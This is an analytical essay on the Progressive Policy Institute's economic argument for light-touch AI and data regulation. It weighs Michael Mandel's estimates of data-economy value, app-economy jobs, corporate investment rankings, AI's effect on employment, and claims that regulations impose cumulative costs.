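# The Progressive Policy Institute's economic case for light-touch AI and data regulation

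## What the Progressive Policy Institute is and what it argues

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., close to the centrist wing of the Democratic Party. Its economists argue that investment in data, software and artificial intelligence makes the American economy richer, and that regulation gets in the way of this more than lawmakers realise. They want Congress to put AI under a single, fairly restrained set of national rules. Free-market groups have made similar arguments for years, but PPI addresses Democrats and differs from those groups on some important points.

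### Origins and people

Will Marshall founded the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) in 1989 as the research arm of the Democratic Leadership Council, a group of politicians who wanted to stop the party's drift to the left during Ronald Reagan's presidency. Bill Clinton chaired the Council before he became president. According to *Will Marshall*, PPI's page about its founder, the institute was the birthplace of the New Democrat movement, whose members combined liberal social views with support for markets and trade, and it became known as Clinton's "idea mill". PPI continued after the Council closed in 2011.

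PPI still places staff in Congress, with the New Democrat Coalition and the Blue Dog Coalition, two groups of moderate House Democrats. In August 2026, *PPI Names Astri Kimball Van Dyke Senior Fellow for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (O'Keefe, 2026) announced that Van Dyke would also work on AI policy in the office of Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who has been studying for a degree in machine learning. She had spent 12 years at Google, most recently as head of its global competition policy team, and before that served in the Obama administration, where her posts included deputy counsel to Vice President Joe Biden.

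Michael Mandel, PPI's chief economist, is the main author of the economic argument. His curriculum vitae lists a Harvard doctorate in economics (1985), four years of teaching at New York University and two decades at the magazine BusinessWeek, where he was chief economist from 2001 to 2009. He joined PPI in 2010 and has run a consulting firm, South Mountain Economics, since the same year. Andrew Fung, a senior analyst who has written with Mandel on corporate investment, applied the reasoning to AI. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, Fung (2025) asked Congress to temporarily ban state AI regulation while it wrote a national law.

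### The argument in four premises

Mandel and Fung have made their case piecemeal, in work on apps, broadband, privacy and red tape. The summary below is a rough reconstruction of their overall argument and does not use PPI's wording.

1. Investment in digital technology and AI raises productivity (output per hour worked) and creates jobs, and it does both to a greater extent than official statistics show.
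2. Rules cost more together than the sum of their separate costs, and governments rarely remove them.
3. When many authorities regulate a new technology early, they prevent experiments, and nobody can count the value of an experiment that never took place.
4. General law can handle most of the harms, or lawmakers can correct them later.

Therefore, lawmakers should prune old rules and govern AI through one restrained national framework.

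Premise 1 is a long-standing theme of Mandel's. In 2012 he published a paper, with the word "unmeasured" in its title, on what he called the data-driven economy, the part of the economy that produces, moves and uses data. He has since estimated the number of "App Economy" jobs in many countries, counting jobs that build, maintain or support mobile apps and the other jobs those support. Fung extends the premise to AI mostly by citing forecasts, including a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add nearly $7 trillion to world output over ten years. That forecast isn't evidence of what AI has already done.

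Mandel illustrated premise 2 with an analogy in *The Progressive Policy Institute's Push to Cut Bureaucracy*, an interview with Meyer from the Obama years. One pebble thrown into a stream has no effect, but a hundred make a dam, and it makes no sense to ask which pebble did it. Mandel said he doesn't call any particular rule "bad", since most rules have some reason behind them. The problem, he argued, is that legislators add rules in response to whatever problem is in front of them, while an agency that wants to undo a rule must go through the same long hearings it needed to make one. He proposed an independent commission that would send Congress packages of old rules to change or repeal.

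Fung supplies most of premise 3, warning that heavy-handed rules can stifle the experiments developers use to refine AI. Fung does not estimate how large the loss would be, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a product that a firm never tried leaves no financial record. The paper's one cost figure, for a patchwork of state privacy laws, covers what companies would spend on compliance.

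PPI's writers explain premise 4 the least, though their argument depends heavily on it. Fung would accept a three-year ban on new state AI rules. That is reasonable only if existing law covers most of the harms that could arise in that time, or if fixing them can wait. Fung evidently thinks this is true for three years but not for ten, because the paper rejects the ten-year freeze then before Congress as likely to leave people with no recourse against severe harms. Premise 4 therefore holds only for a limited time, and Fung does not explain why the limit falls where it does.

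Premise 4, that harms can be corrected later, also fits awkwardly with Fung's own history of privacy law. Congress tried to pass a national privacy act in 2022 and again in 2024, and failed both times. Fung blames the growing number of state laws, which gave legislators something local to defend. That may be right, but anyone who proposes to correct harms later has to say who will correct them, and Fung has in mind the same Congress that failed to pass a privacy act.

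Pruning existing rules follows fairly directly from premise 2. AI rules, however, are new, and Mandel told Meyer that old rules mattered much more than new ones; his proposed commission would have left alone anything less than ten years old. The worry about rules in combination does carry over to AI, since a company that sells in every state would face all the state laws at once. That is a reason for a single national framework but not for a restrained one, because a strict federal law would end the conflict between states just as well. The case for restraint has to come from premises 3 and 4, which are the hardest to measure.

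### Between permissionless innovation and precaution

PPI wants what is usually called light-touch regulation, meaning a few general rules under which most uses are legal unless someone shows that they do harm. Fung's version would require transparency, protect competition and guard against abusive uses of AI, while leaving developers the "freedom to experiment".

Precautionary regulation requires developers to put safeguards in place, or show that a technology is safe, before anyone uses it. Drug approval works this way. The California Policy Center's *"Permissionless Innovation" Key to Economic Growth* quotes a harsher definition from Adam Thierer, a critic of the approach, under which new technology stays restricted until its developers prove that it will not harm anyone, or harm cultural norms or business models. Hardly any real rule requires that much. A law requiring companies to test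 hiring software for bias before selling it would also be precautionary, but far milder.

Thierer prefers permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try a new technology without prior approval and that the law deals with harms as they appear. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, credits the phrase to Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, who was referring to private gatekeepers rather than governments. At the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, Thierer turned it into a doctrine about regulation. The centre's *Permissionless Innovation*, a checklist for policymakers, urges them to make the principle the "lodestar" for all future decisions. When Darrell West of the Brookings Institution announced the end of the permissionless era, Thierer answered him in Discourse (2021). He was still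 making the case in 2025, by then at the R Street Institute, as RealClearPolicy's *Regulation and the Case for Permissionless Innovation* (2025) reports.

PPI's writers do not seem to use the phrase "permissionless innovation". It is absent from Fung's paper, Mandel's interview with Meyer, the announcement of Van Dyke's fellowship and the titles of the roughly one hundred PPI papers on Mandel's curriculum vitae. Someone at the institute may have used it since 1989, but PPI's writers do not present this argument under that name. They do share the idea. Fung writes of "freedom to experiment", and the same words appear in the summary of the Mercatus Center's *“Permissionless Innovation” & the Grand Tech Policy Clash of Visions to Come*. People have also moved between the two camps. Caleb Watney, once PPI's director of innovation policy, had earlier worked at both R Street and Mercatus, according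 to the Federation of American Scientists' profile page, *Caleb Watney*.

Still, PPI is not libertarian. In their interview, Meyer wanted to slow the growth of new federal rules and pressed Mandel for proposals to do so. Mandel declined, saying that as many people think there are too few regulations as think there are too many, and that he saw no consensus for either view. He wanted to reduce regulation's burden on the economy without reducing consumer protection. Fung also wants Congress to pass a "comprehensive" AI law, whereas a libertarian would be content with no new AI laws from the states or Congress.

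The Progressive Policy Institute disagrees with the party's left about large companies. In the institute's *Investment Heroes* (2024), a sponsored message on the news site Axios, Mandel said that progressives usually stress the need to regulate such firms, but that working-class Americans also gain from policies that get the firms to invest at home. He would regulate bad corporate behaviour and encourage good behaviour. Many progressives see the firms' power itself as the problem. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has published a database of what it calls AI villains, and Common Dreams quotes its complaint that government shares the industry's wish to see AI "embedded everywhere". In August 2026 the group also warned that AI companies were hiring former Biden officials to win lax rules. Van Dyke has since moved the other way, from Google to a congressional office, which is unlikely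 to reassure such critics.

### Who pays for the work

PPI's legal name is the Third Way Foundation, but it is separate from the think tank Third Way. Its revenue grew from $1.0 million in 2011 to $11.1 million in 2024, according to tax data in ProPublica's *The Third Way Foundation Inc*. Contributions made up 87 percent of the 2024 total. The data do not identify the donors, and Media Bias Fact Check's *Progressive Policy Institute (PPI)* found no detailed account of them on PPI's website.

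Some donors disclose their support themselves. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), which lists the groups its US policy team gives the most to, includes the Third Way Foundation but gives no amount. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) lists PPI among the recipients of $10,000 or more. Amazon adds that it may not agree with every position of the groups it supports, but expects the money to help advance policy goals in line with its interests.

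Other gifts appear in the tax filings of the nonprofits that make them. Grantable's *The Third Way Foundation Inc* traces $5.3 million in such gifts from 2020 to 2024. The Walton Family Foundation gave the most, mainly for work on schools, and a telecommunications trade group gave $100,000. PPI took in about $46 million in contributions over those five years, by ProPublica's figures, so the traceable grants make up roughly a ninth of the total. Companies don't file the form Grantable relies on, so their direct gifts don't appear. These records are not enough to determine what share of PPI's budget comes from technology firms.

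The sharpest criticism of PPI's technology work comes from the Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding*, published in August 2021. The watchdog counted 58 organisations, including PPI, that had taken money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon since 2015, and said many of them give the companies "reliable cover". It cited PPI's opposition to breaking up the technology giants, its criticism of a House antitrust report that had found against them, and its testimony in their defence. This shows that PPI took the money and held these views, but not that the money led to the views. The list also includes the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter enforcement of competition law.

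PPI answered a similar charge about its work on health insurance. The Intercept's *PhRMA Is Funding a Democratic Think Tank* (2019) reported that the drug industry's trade association had given PPI's parent foundation $615,000 since 2009 while PPI campaigned against a single national health insurer. Lindsay Lewis, then executive director, replied that PPI does no paid-for work, that donors have no control, and that, by design, its researchers do not know who the donors are. He said PPI's view of health insurance had not changed in 25 years.

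The assurance about researchers is weaker than it sounds where technology is concerned, since Google and Amazon publish their lists and anyone on the staff can read them. Lewis's point about consistency deserves more weight. Mandel's cover stories at BusinessWeek include "Unmasking the Economy" (2006) and "The GDP Mirage" (2009), so his doubts about official statistics appear to predate his job at PPI, and no PPI donor can have bought them. But a donor can find someone who already holds an opinion it likes and pay for more work arguing it. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025) covers think tanks that take money from governments and Pentagon contractors, a different set of donors. The Quincy Institute, which published the brief, associates such money with the risks of self-censorship and "perspective filtering", both of which can occur without anyone writing anything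 false.

So funding is a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't refute it. In 2024, PPI's annual ranking of "Investment Heroes" put Amazon first, with an estimated $36.8 billion of American investment in the previous year, and Google's parent Alphabet second. Both companies donate to PPI. But Mandel's team worked from public financial accounts, so a sceptic can redo the estimate, and if it holds up, Amazon's donation has no bearing on it. The money might instead have influenced the choice to rank companies by how much they spend and to call the winners heroes.

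Readers can apply the same check to much of premise 1, including the studies that industry groups commissioned, but not to premise 3. If nobody can count the experiments that regulation prevents, readers have to rely on the judgement of those who say they are many and valuable, and it is fair to ask who funds the people making that claim.

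## Digital investment, productivity and jobs

### Data as a third category

Mandel (2012), in *Beyond Goods and Services*, based his case for the data-driven economy on a gap in official statistics, which divide output into goods and services. Goods, such as shirts, are tangible and people can store them, while services, such as haircuts, are intangible and people consume them as they are produced. Mandel argued that data fits neither description, because it is intangible but people can store it, send it abroad and use it long after collecting it. He wanted statisticians to make data a third category.

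One of Mandel's examples was internet access. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, reported that households' consumption of internet access, adjusted for prices, had peaked in spring 2011 and fallen since. Over roughly the same period, the number of smartphone owners rose by 45 percent. Mandel called the official picture "simply absurd". He also found that BEA's measure of mobile phone services had tracked the number of subscribers almost exactly since 2002, so a subscriber who moved from phone calls to streaming video added nothing to it. In *Why GDP and productivity growth may be underestimated*, Mandel (2015) gave the example of a hospital that pays staff to clean up its electronic patient records. BEA treats their wages as an expense rather than an investment, though the records will be useful for years.

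In the 2012 paper, Mandel also estimated how much growth the official statistics missed. Americans were spending about $300 billion a year on mobile, cable, internet and landline services. He looked at indicators of use, such as minutes spent on mobile devices and Facebook's monthly users. Several had risen by about 30 percent in a year, so he assumed that data consumption had grown at that rate. Thirty percent of $300 billion is $90 billion, or nearly 0.6 percent of a $15.5 trillion economy. A fuller version of the calculation put GDP growth in the first half of 2012 at 2.3 percent, compared with the official 1.7 percent.

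The complaint about measurement is sound, but the estimate is weak because it treats growth in use as growth in value. Someone who spends 30 percent longer on Facebook doesn't necessarily get 30 percent more out of it. If the value had grown by 10 percent, the same arithmetic would add only about 0.2 percentage points. Mandel called his results "illustrative rather than conclusive". That caution is missing from the Progressive Policy Institute's press release, *PPI Unveils New Study, Rome Conference on The Data-Driven Economy* (2012). The release lists executives from Google and Microsoft among the conference's speakers.

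Later work supports a more modest version of the claim. *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) estimates what GDP would be if the statistics treated data like a physical asset, and puts the value of data at about 1.5 percent of GDP. It values data as an asset, whereas Mandel estimated what consumers use, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. An omission of 1.5 percent is real, but small for something Mandel wanted to place beside goods and services.

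### Is data like oil?

Five years later, Mandel (2017), in *The Economic Impact of Data*, argued against the slogan that data is the new oil. The supply of oil is fixed, a few producers can control it, and burning it uses it up. The supply of data keeps growing, and data is also nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same data without depleting it. Mandel concluded that nobody can monopolise data. He added that raw data is worth little until someone analyses it together with other data.

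He drew conclusions from this for privacy law. If data were like oil, strict rules would make sense, since they would let people profit from their data as landowners profit from the oil under their land. But if the value comes from combining many people's data, each person who withholds some makes the rest less useful. A patient also can't be expected to opt in to a cancer study that nobody has thought of yet. Mandel therefore wanted regulators to:

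- require opt-in consent only for the riskiest uses, with opt-outs or default permission for others
- let firms link records by default once they have removed people's identities
- recognise the benefits of letting data cross borders
- treat innovation as a secondary goal alongside privacy, on the model of the Federal Reserve's dual mandate.

Mandel's proposal on linking records is less safe than he made it sound. He argued that privacy improves with scale because the danger comes "not from too much data, but from too little". That can be true of published averages, but when a firm links several records about the same person, each added detail narrows down who that person could be, even if the records don't include a name.

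A larger problem with the claim about monopoly is that Mandel inferred it partly from data being nonrival. Something nonrival can still be excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it, and a shop's sales records are both. Mandel used the example of household electricity use, saying that any electric provider has enough information to design a smarter grid. That is true of an established provider but not of a start-up with no customers. His example of location data is stronger, because a map app and a restaurant app can each collect it from the same phone.

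*Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity* (Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that firms hoard data for their own use. Its examples include Amazon's sales forecasts and Google's tests of web pages, though companies do share other data, such as credit scores and vehicle histories. This hoarding doesn't show that large technology firms have monopolies. The paper also cites earlier work by Corrado and colleagues which suggests that American private industries have not earned abnormal profits once all their intangible assets are counted. Data can be monopolised, but showing that a particular firm has done so requires evidence about that firm.

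Data hoarding also complicates the case against regulation. Corrado and colleagues note that European and Californian privacy laws limit sales of data to third parties and could affect the pace of innovation, which fits Mandel's worry. But they also point to Britain's open banking policy, which helps new firms compete through shared financial data. If reusing data creates growth, some rules will increase growth by getting more data shared.

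### Where the productivity went

Corrado and colleagues' main result is harder to reconcile with PPI's case. They measured investment in data in nine European countries and found that about half of intangible capital, which includes software, research, designs and brands, is essentially data. In their model, data makes investment more efficient, which they estimate adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. But when firms keep their data to themselves, other firms learn less from them. They estimate that this may have taken as much as 0.3 to 0.4 points off recent growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

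Corrado and colleagues conclude that the rise of data has, on balance, contributed to the slowdown in productivity growth so far. Like Mandel's 2012 estimate, theirs depends on a model and on a good deal of measurement that official statistics don't provide. But if they are right, firms can profit from investing in data while the rest of the economy gains little.

In the 2017 paper, Mandel divided the private sector into digital industries, such as telecoms, finance and professional services, and physical ones, such as construction, manufacturing and health care. Between 2000 and 2015 productivity, which he measured as real output per full-time employee, grew by 2.7 percent a year in the digital group and 0.8 percent in the physical group. The digital industries employed a quarter of private-sector workers but made 70 percent of the investment in information technology. He inferred that physical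 industries would do better if they used more data.

That may be so, but a builder differs from a software company in many ways besides how much data it uses, so the comparison can't show what data would do for the builder. The 2017 paper took the division from *Coming Productivity Boom*, a report Mandel wrote with Bret Swanson that year. The Technology CEO Council, an industry group, later submitted the report to the Senate banking committee. The gap has not closed since then. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Mandel in PYMNTS* (2026) quoted Mandel as saying that productivity was growing rapidly in the information sector but that growth in the physical sector had slowed "to close to zero". He presented this as an economic and political problem and did not claim that the boom had arrived.

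### Counting app jobs

PPI's best-known evidence on jobs is its count of App Economy jobs. Mandel (2016), in *App Economy–methodology and references (Part 3)*, set out a standardised version of the method he had used since 2012. The numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

1. Search the job site Indeed for postings that contain words such as "iOS", "Android" or "app". Suppose there are 20,000.
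2. Read a sample and discard the false matches, such as an advertisement for a truck driver who can use an app. If 60 percent of the sample are real app jobs, the validation ratio is 0.6, which leaves 12,000 postings.
3. Compare postings for all IT jobs with official IT employment. If 4 million people work in IT and there are 400,000 IT postings, each posting stands for ten workers.
4. Multiply 12,000 by ten to get 120,000 "core" app jobs.
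5. Add two more jobs for every core job. These are "indirect" jobs, such as marketing staff at the same company, and "spillover" jobs, such as restaurant workers nearby. The total is 360,000.

Mandel describes the ratio in the third step as postings to employment, but the multiplication only works if it is employment to postings.

Mandel calls the fourth step the key one. It assumes that app employers post as many job ads per worker as other IT employers. Employers in a fast-growing field probably post more, because they are hiring more. If each app posting represented only five workers, the hypothetical total would fall to 180,000. The fifth step matters just as much, since two-thirds of the final number comes from a multiplier that Mandel assumes and calls conservative.

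The first count of app economy jobs, in February 2012, came to 466,000. Mandel did it through his own consulting firm for TechNet, a technology industry advocacy group, and a later study that year was for CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. PPI itself published the next national figure, 752,000, in Mandel's *The Data Economy Is Much, Much Bigger Than You (and the Government)* (2013). Mandel and Shapiro's *U.S. App Economy Update, 2022* put the total at 2.564 million as of January 2022.

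These are gross counts. They estimate how many people do work connected with apps, not how many more people have jobs because apps exist. A programmer who switches from building websites to building apps adds one to the App Economy count without increasing total employment. So does a restaurant worker whose customers used to work at a newspaper and now work at an app company. The counts also don't subtract jobs that apps displace. Mandel and Shapiro mention that banks were closing branches as they did more business remotely, but they include banks' app developers without subtracting any teller jobs lost.

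They nevertheless compare the 2.564 million with the roughly 13 million jobs that the whole economy added after Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and say that the App Economy contributed about 20 percent of job growth. The 13 million is a net figure, from which job losses have already been subtracted, so dividing one number by the other doesn't give a valid share. The multiplier is also a problem, because if every industry claimed two extra jobs for each of its own, the total would be three times the number of people at work. The Progressive Policy Institute's *As Boom Lures App Creators, Tough Part Is Making a Living* (2012) quotes Mandel's warning about a related problem, that the same person may write an Apple app one day and an Android app the next, so nobody should add up the figures from every study.

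### The Investment Heroes

PPI's annual investment ranking is more solid, because it starts from audited accounts. For *Investment Heroes 2025*, Mandel and Fung (2025) took the 200 largest companies in the Fortune 500, left out banks and most insurers, and collected each company's worldwide capital spending from its annual report. Most multinationals don't report how much of that they spend in the United States. Where a company didn't, they estimated the amount from changes in the value of its US property and equipment, or else from the US share of its assets, employees or revenue. For Microsoft, they averaged the US shares of revenue and long-lived assets. They acknowledge that the results are "estimates based on limited information".

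The top 25 firms invested $403 billion in the United States in 2024, up 23 percent. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft accounted for $167 billion of that total and about seven-eighths of the increase. Their spending rose by 66 percent as they built data centres for AI. The other 21 firms raised their investment by 4.2 percent, less than the 5.3 percent rise in business investment across the country.

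The investment boom has continued. Ten large technology companies raised their capital and research spending from 12.5 percent of their assets in early 2018 to 22 percent in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research reported in EconoTimes' *US tech firms lift investment to 22% of assets* (2026). When PPI launched the next edition of its ranking in September 2026, The Hill reported that the AI build-out had pushed technology firms to the top.

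The invitation to that launch, the Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI's 2026 Investment Heroes Awards and Reception* (2026), describes investment that "creates jobs". In an earlier interview with The Washington Post, excerpted by the institute, Mandel said that investment follows innovation and jobs follow investment. The ranking measures only spending, so a million dollars of servers counts for as much as a million dollars of new shops, though the two may employ very different numbers of people.

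### AI and employment

In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. In *Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market*, Mandel (2025) thought this highly unlikely.

Mandel's best argument was historical. Total employment in shops, warehouses and local delivery rose by a million between 2017 and 2024, although commentators had predicted that online shopping would destroy retail work. The number of retail sales jobs did fall by 15 to 20 percent, but the total is net of those losses, unlike the App Economy count. The outcome wasn't obvious in advance even to Mandel, who wrote in 2012 that online retailing "requires far fewer workers" than the traditional kind. This one case shows that a forecast of collapse can be wrong, but it doesn't show that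 the next such forecast will be wrong too.

Mandel also argued that businesses take years to adopt a new technology. A drug company that uses AI to prepare its marketing presentations still has to wait for its clinical trials. This is plausible, but slow adoption would delay both any job losses and the productivity gains that PPI expects from AI. His two remaining reasons are weaker. He hoped that AI would modernise industries such as housing, food and child care and create jobs there, including for people without degrees. He also pointed out that a third of the net new jobs for graduates since 2019 had gone to people born abroad, so Donald Trump's restrictions on immigration could leave employers short of skilled workers. A shortage might keep graduate unemployment down, but it has no bearing on whether AI can do graduates' work.

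The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) offers a partial test. The lab used payroll records up to April 2026 to follow 25,000 American firms, which had 4.6 million workers when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their work is to AI. After the release, employment grew by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed group and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. That difference is modest, but it was much larger among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by 3.8 percent a year in exposed occupations and grew by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. At that rate, young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell by about one eighth over the period.

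Economists disagree about what caused the fall in junior hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites one study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to those that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age but no link to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall to remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. Stanford's sample excludes firms that opened or closed during the five years it covers, so it doesn't represent the whole labour market.

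Mandel was right that no general collapse in employment had come by the spring of 2026, but only about one of the five years Amodei allowed had passed. Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs, so the losses among young workers matter more to this dispute than those workers' share of employment suggests. Whatever their cause, these losses can go unnoticed when total national employment is steady.

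The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break from recent levels in total factor productivity growth. PPI could reply that official statistics miss the gains, as Mandel has said of data since 2012. They may well miss some, but PPI would need separate evidence that the gains exist, because otherwise it could explain away any disappointing figure in the same way.

### From a valuable sector to a costly rule

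PPI's estimates would not show that regulation does much damage even if they were all correct. The output lost to a rule is the size of the sector multiplied by the share of its activity that the rule prevents. Mandel's work on data, apps and investment estimates the size of the sector. Estimating the share requires comparing similar firms or places with and without the rule, or the same ones before and after it.

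Mandel covered this step only briefly in 2012. He argued that data drives growth, then warned that "excessive" regulation of privacy and data could harm growth. The warning is true by definition, because "excessive" already implies harm, and it leaves open which rules are excessive. His 2017 paper cited a forecast of what European privacy law would cost, but the forecast was from 2013, before the law existed.

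Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft increased their American investment by two-thirds in a year when European and Californian privacy laws were both in force. The laws didn't prevent that increase, but the total doesn't show whether the firms would have invested more without the laws.

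## Why rules may cost more together than separately

Measuring what one rule costs the economy is hard. PPI's second premise, that rules cost more together than separately, is harder still to test.

### Three ways rules can add up

Mandel and Carew (2013), in *Regulatory Improvement Commission*, define regulatory accumulation as the "natural buildup of regulations over time". They say that even if each rule passes a cost-benefit test, the whole set can slow the economy through three mechanisms.

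The Progressive Policy Institute calls one way this can happen "pebbles in a stream", Mandel's old image of pebbles that are harmless separately but together make a dam. Its comparison with road repairs is clearer. If a city closes one road, drivers take another. If it closes a second and a third, drivers run out of other routes and traffic stops, even though every repair was worth doing. In the same way, a rule may cost a firm almost nothing while the firm has other ways to do the same thing, but a great deal once other rules have blocked them.

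Their example is mobile health apps. In 2013, the developer of an app for people with diabetes might have had to:

- follow HIPAA, the federal law on patient privacy
- get approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which had not yet said which apps needed more testing
- get approval from the Federal Communications Commission, depending on the device
- persuade the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid to pay for the app.

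Mandel and Carew grant that each hurdle serves a purpose and that the loss of innovation is "difficult to quantify". They instead point to the fast pace of ordinary consumer apps as a comparison. The comparison is loose because a faulty diabetes app is more likely to injure someone than a faulty photo app. Health apps would probably reach the market more slowly even if the four sets of rules didn't interfere with one another. They also warned that rules on data could pile up and slow the data-driven economy, and data privacy was already on their list in 2013.

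Particular rules can also interact directly. Crash safety standards favour heavy cars, while fuel economy standards favour light ones, so a carmaker that has to meet both spends more on engineering than the two standards would have cost separately. That extra spending is the interaction cost.

The last mechanism, "behavioral overload", concerns managers' attention. As rules multiply, managers put compliance ahead of new products, and staff follow the rules that inspectors are likely to enforce rather than the most important ones. This should worry supporters of regulation too, because if workers miss an important safety rule in a thick rulebook, the public loses protection as well as money.

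### The arithmetic

The cost of two rules, A and B, can be written as:

C(A and B) = C(A) + C(B) + I(A,B)

C(A) and C(B) are what each rule would cost alone, and I(A,B) is the interaction cost. Mandel and Carew suppose that each rule alone costs $10 million and the interaction adds another $10 million. The total is then $30 million, but a regulator who adds the separate estimates gets $20 million.

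The Progressive Policy Institute concludes that costs in aggregate will be "automatically higher", which does not follow. Its $10 million interaction cost is a hypothetical example, and the interaction cost, I(A,B), can also be negative. Suppose two privacy laws would each cost a firm $10 million separately, including $6 million for the same inventory of customer data. The firm needs only one inventory, so it pays $14 million for both laws instead of $20 million, and I(A,B) is minus $6 million.

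Benefits can interact too. A rule that makes firms tell customers about data breaches is worth more if another rule lets those customers take their data elsewhere. But two rules that prevent the same accident are worth less together than the sum of their separate estimates, because the accident can only be prevented once. A full account needs an interaction term for benefits as well as one for costs, and the sign of each depends on the particular rules.

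The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. But most pairs probably interact very little. A carmaker's airbag standard, for example, has little to do with its financial reporting rules.

### What the totals can and can't show

Mandel and Carew's simplest evidence is the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, which reached 169,301 pages in 2011, up 138 percent since 1975. They call this an extraordinary amount for a typical business to know and comply with. But no business has to comply with all of it, because the code covers subjects as different as nuclear reactors and fisheries. Pages that grant exemptions also add as much to the total as pages that ban something.

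They also cite an estimate, made for the Small Business Administration, that federal rules cost $1.7 trillion in 2008. Nicole and Mark Crain calculated this total by adding the costs of four categories of regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations*. More than 70 percent of it came from one category, "economic" regulation. The Crains estimated that part with a regression on an index of regulatory quality, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Congressional Research Service Report Finds Major Trouble in SBA's Regulatory Costs* objects that the underlying data were opinion polls about the regulatory climate. Irons and Green (2011), in *Flaws call for rejecting Crain and Crain model*, said the figure was "not worth repeating". Both critics come from groups that favour regulation, but a poll about the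 business climate is a poor basis for a trillion-dollar estimate.

Larger totals have appeared since. Reason's *Federal Regulatory Compliance Costs $2 Trillion Annually* (2026) reports an estimate of over $2 trillion from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for deregulation, and one of about $3 trillion for 2022 from the National Association of Manufacturers. The institute itself called these costs unknowable in the heading of an earlier edition, *The Unknowable Costs of Regulation and Intervention and a $1.939 Trillion Estimate*. Even a correct total would not settle the question of accumulation, because it would not separate the interaction costs from what the rules would have cost individually.

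The government's own figures, which Mandel and Carew quote, allow a rough check. For major rules reviewed in the ten years to September 2011, where agencies had put a money value on both sides, annual benefits came to between $141 billion and $700 billion and annual costs to between $43.3 billion and $67.3 billion. The least favourable combination is the lowest benefit and the highest cost:

$141 billion − $67.3 billion = $73.7 billion

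Interaction costs would have to exceed about $74 billion a year, more than the total of the rules' separate costs, to cancel even this lowest net benefit. In Mandel and Carew's hypothetical example, interaction costs equal only half of the separate costs. Here that would be about $34 billion, leaving a net benefit of $40 billion.

The check is limited because agencies produced the estimates for their own rules, and they often don't produce any. In 2014 they put a money value on both benefits and costs for fewer than a third of major executive-branch rules. The rules could also be worth having as a group even if the latest few are not. But PPI doesn't claim that regulation as a whole does more harm than good, and these figures give no reason to think so. Mandel (2011), in *Reviving Jobs and Innovation*, said that adding up single rules in this way "misses the point" because the problem is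 accumulation. That is a fair criticism of the method, but he still has to show how large the missing cost is.

### Is it the number of rules or the number of regulators?

The closest thing to a direct test is *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2022), in which Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova studied what happens when several federal agencies regulate the same subject. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics. They scored each topic by squaring each agency's share of the words and subtracting the sum of the squares from one. If one agency writes everything, the score is zero. If one writes 75 percent and another writes 25 percent, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.375. They then weighted the topic scores by how much space each topic took up in a company's annual report.

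Companies with more fragmented regulation had higher overheads, lower total factor productivity, lower profits and slower growth. The effect on overheads was small. A rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation went with a rise of about 4 percent of a standard deviation in overheads. The results held after Kalmenovitz and colleagues controlled for the quantity of regulation and compared companies within the same industry. In the version published in 2025, they also found that small firms became more likely to exit.

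This is good evidence that interaction costs exist, but weaker evidence for the pebbles metaphor. The harm was much smaller where agencies wrote documents jointly, which suggests that the main problem is agencies contradicting each other. They could fix that by coordinating, without repealing any rules. Fragmentation also fell for most firms over the period, so its cost probably shrank even though the volume of text in the Federal Register rose until 2016. Overlap can also be useful. White argues in *In Defense of Regulatory Diversity* that having several financial regulators has some value despite the "maddeningly complex" result.

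*Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025), a Statistics Canada study, supports the claim about volume more directly. The count of federal requirements it used rose by 2.1 percent a year from 2006 to 2021. The study linked this increase to a reduction of 1.7 percentage points in the growth of business output and 0.4 points in labour productivity, along with less investment and fewer new firms. It does not compare these losses with the benefits of the rules.

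The study's main equation gives every additional requirement the same effect. Its results can therefore suggest that more rules mean less growth, but not that the thousandth rule reduces growth more than the first, which PPI's argument depends on. The study also counts rules that open markets the same way as rules that close them. In Canadian energy, transport and telecoms, the number of requirements rose while an OECD index of how far regulation restricts competition fell. Airlines, for example, faced more safety and customer service rules in the same decades that the government made it easier to start an airline.

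### A commission to prune old rules

Every president since Jimmy Carter has told agencies to review their old rules. Mandel (2015), in *Toward a 21st Century Regulatory System*, told a Senate committee why he thought this kept failing. Besides the long procedure for undoing a rule, he gave three reasons:

1. Agencies have an interest in defending their past decisions.
2. Congress ordered many of the rules, and an agency can't undo a law.
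3. Agencies review rules one at a time, so they miss the effect of the whole set.

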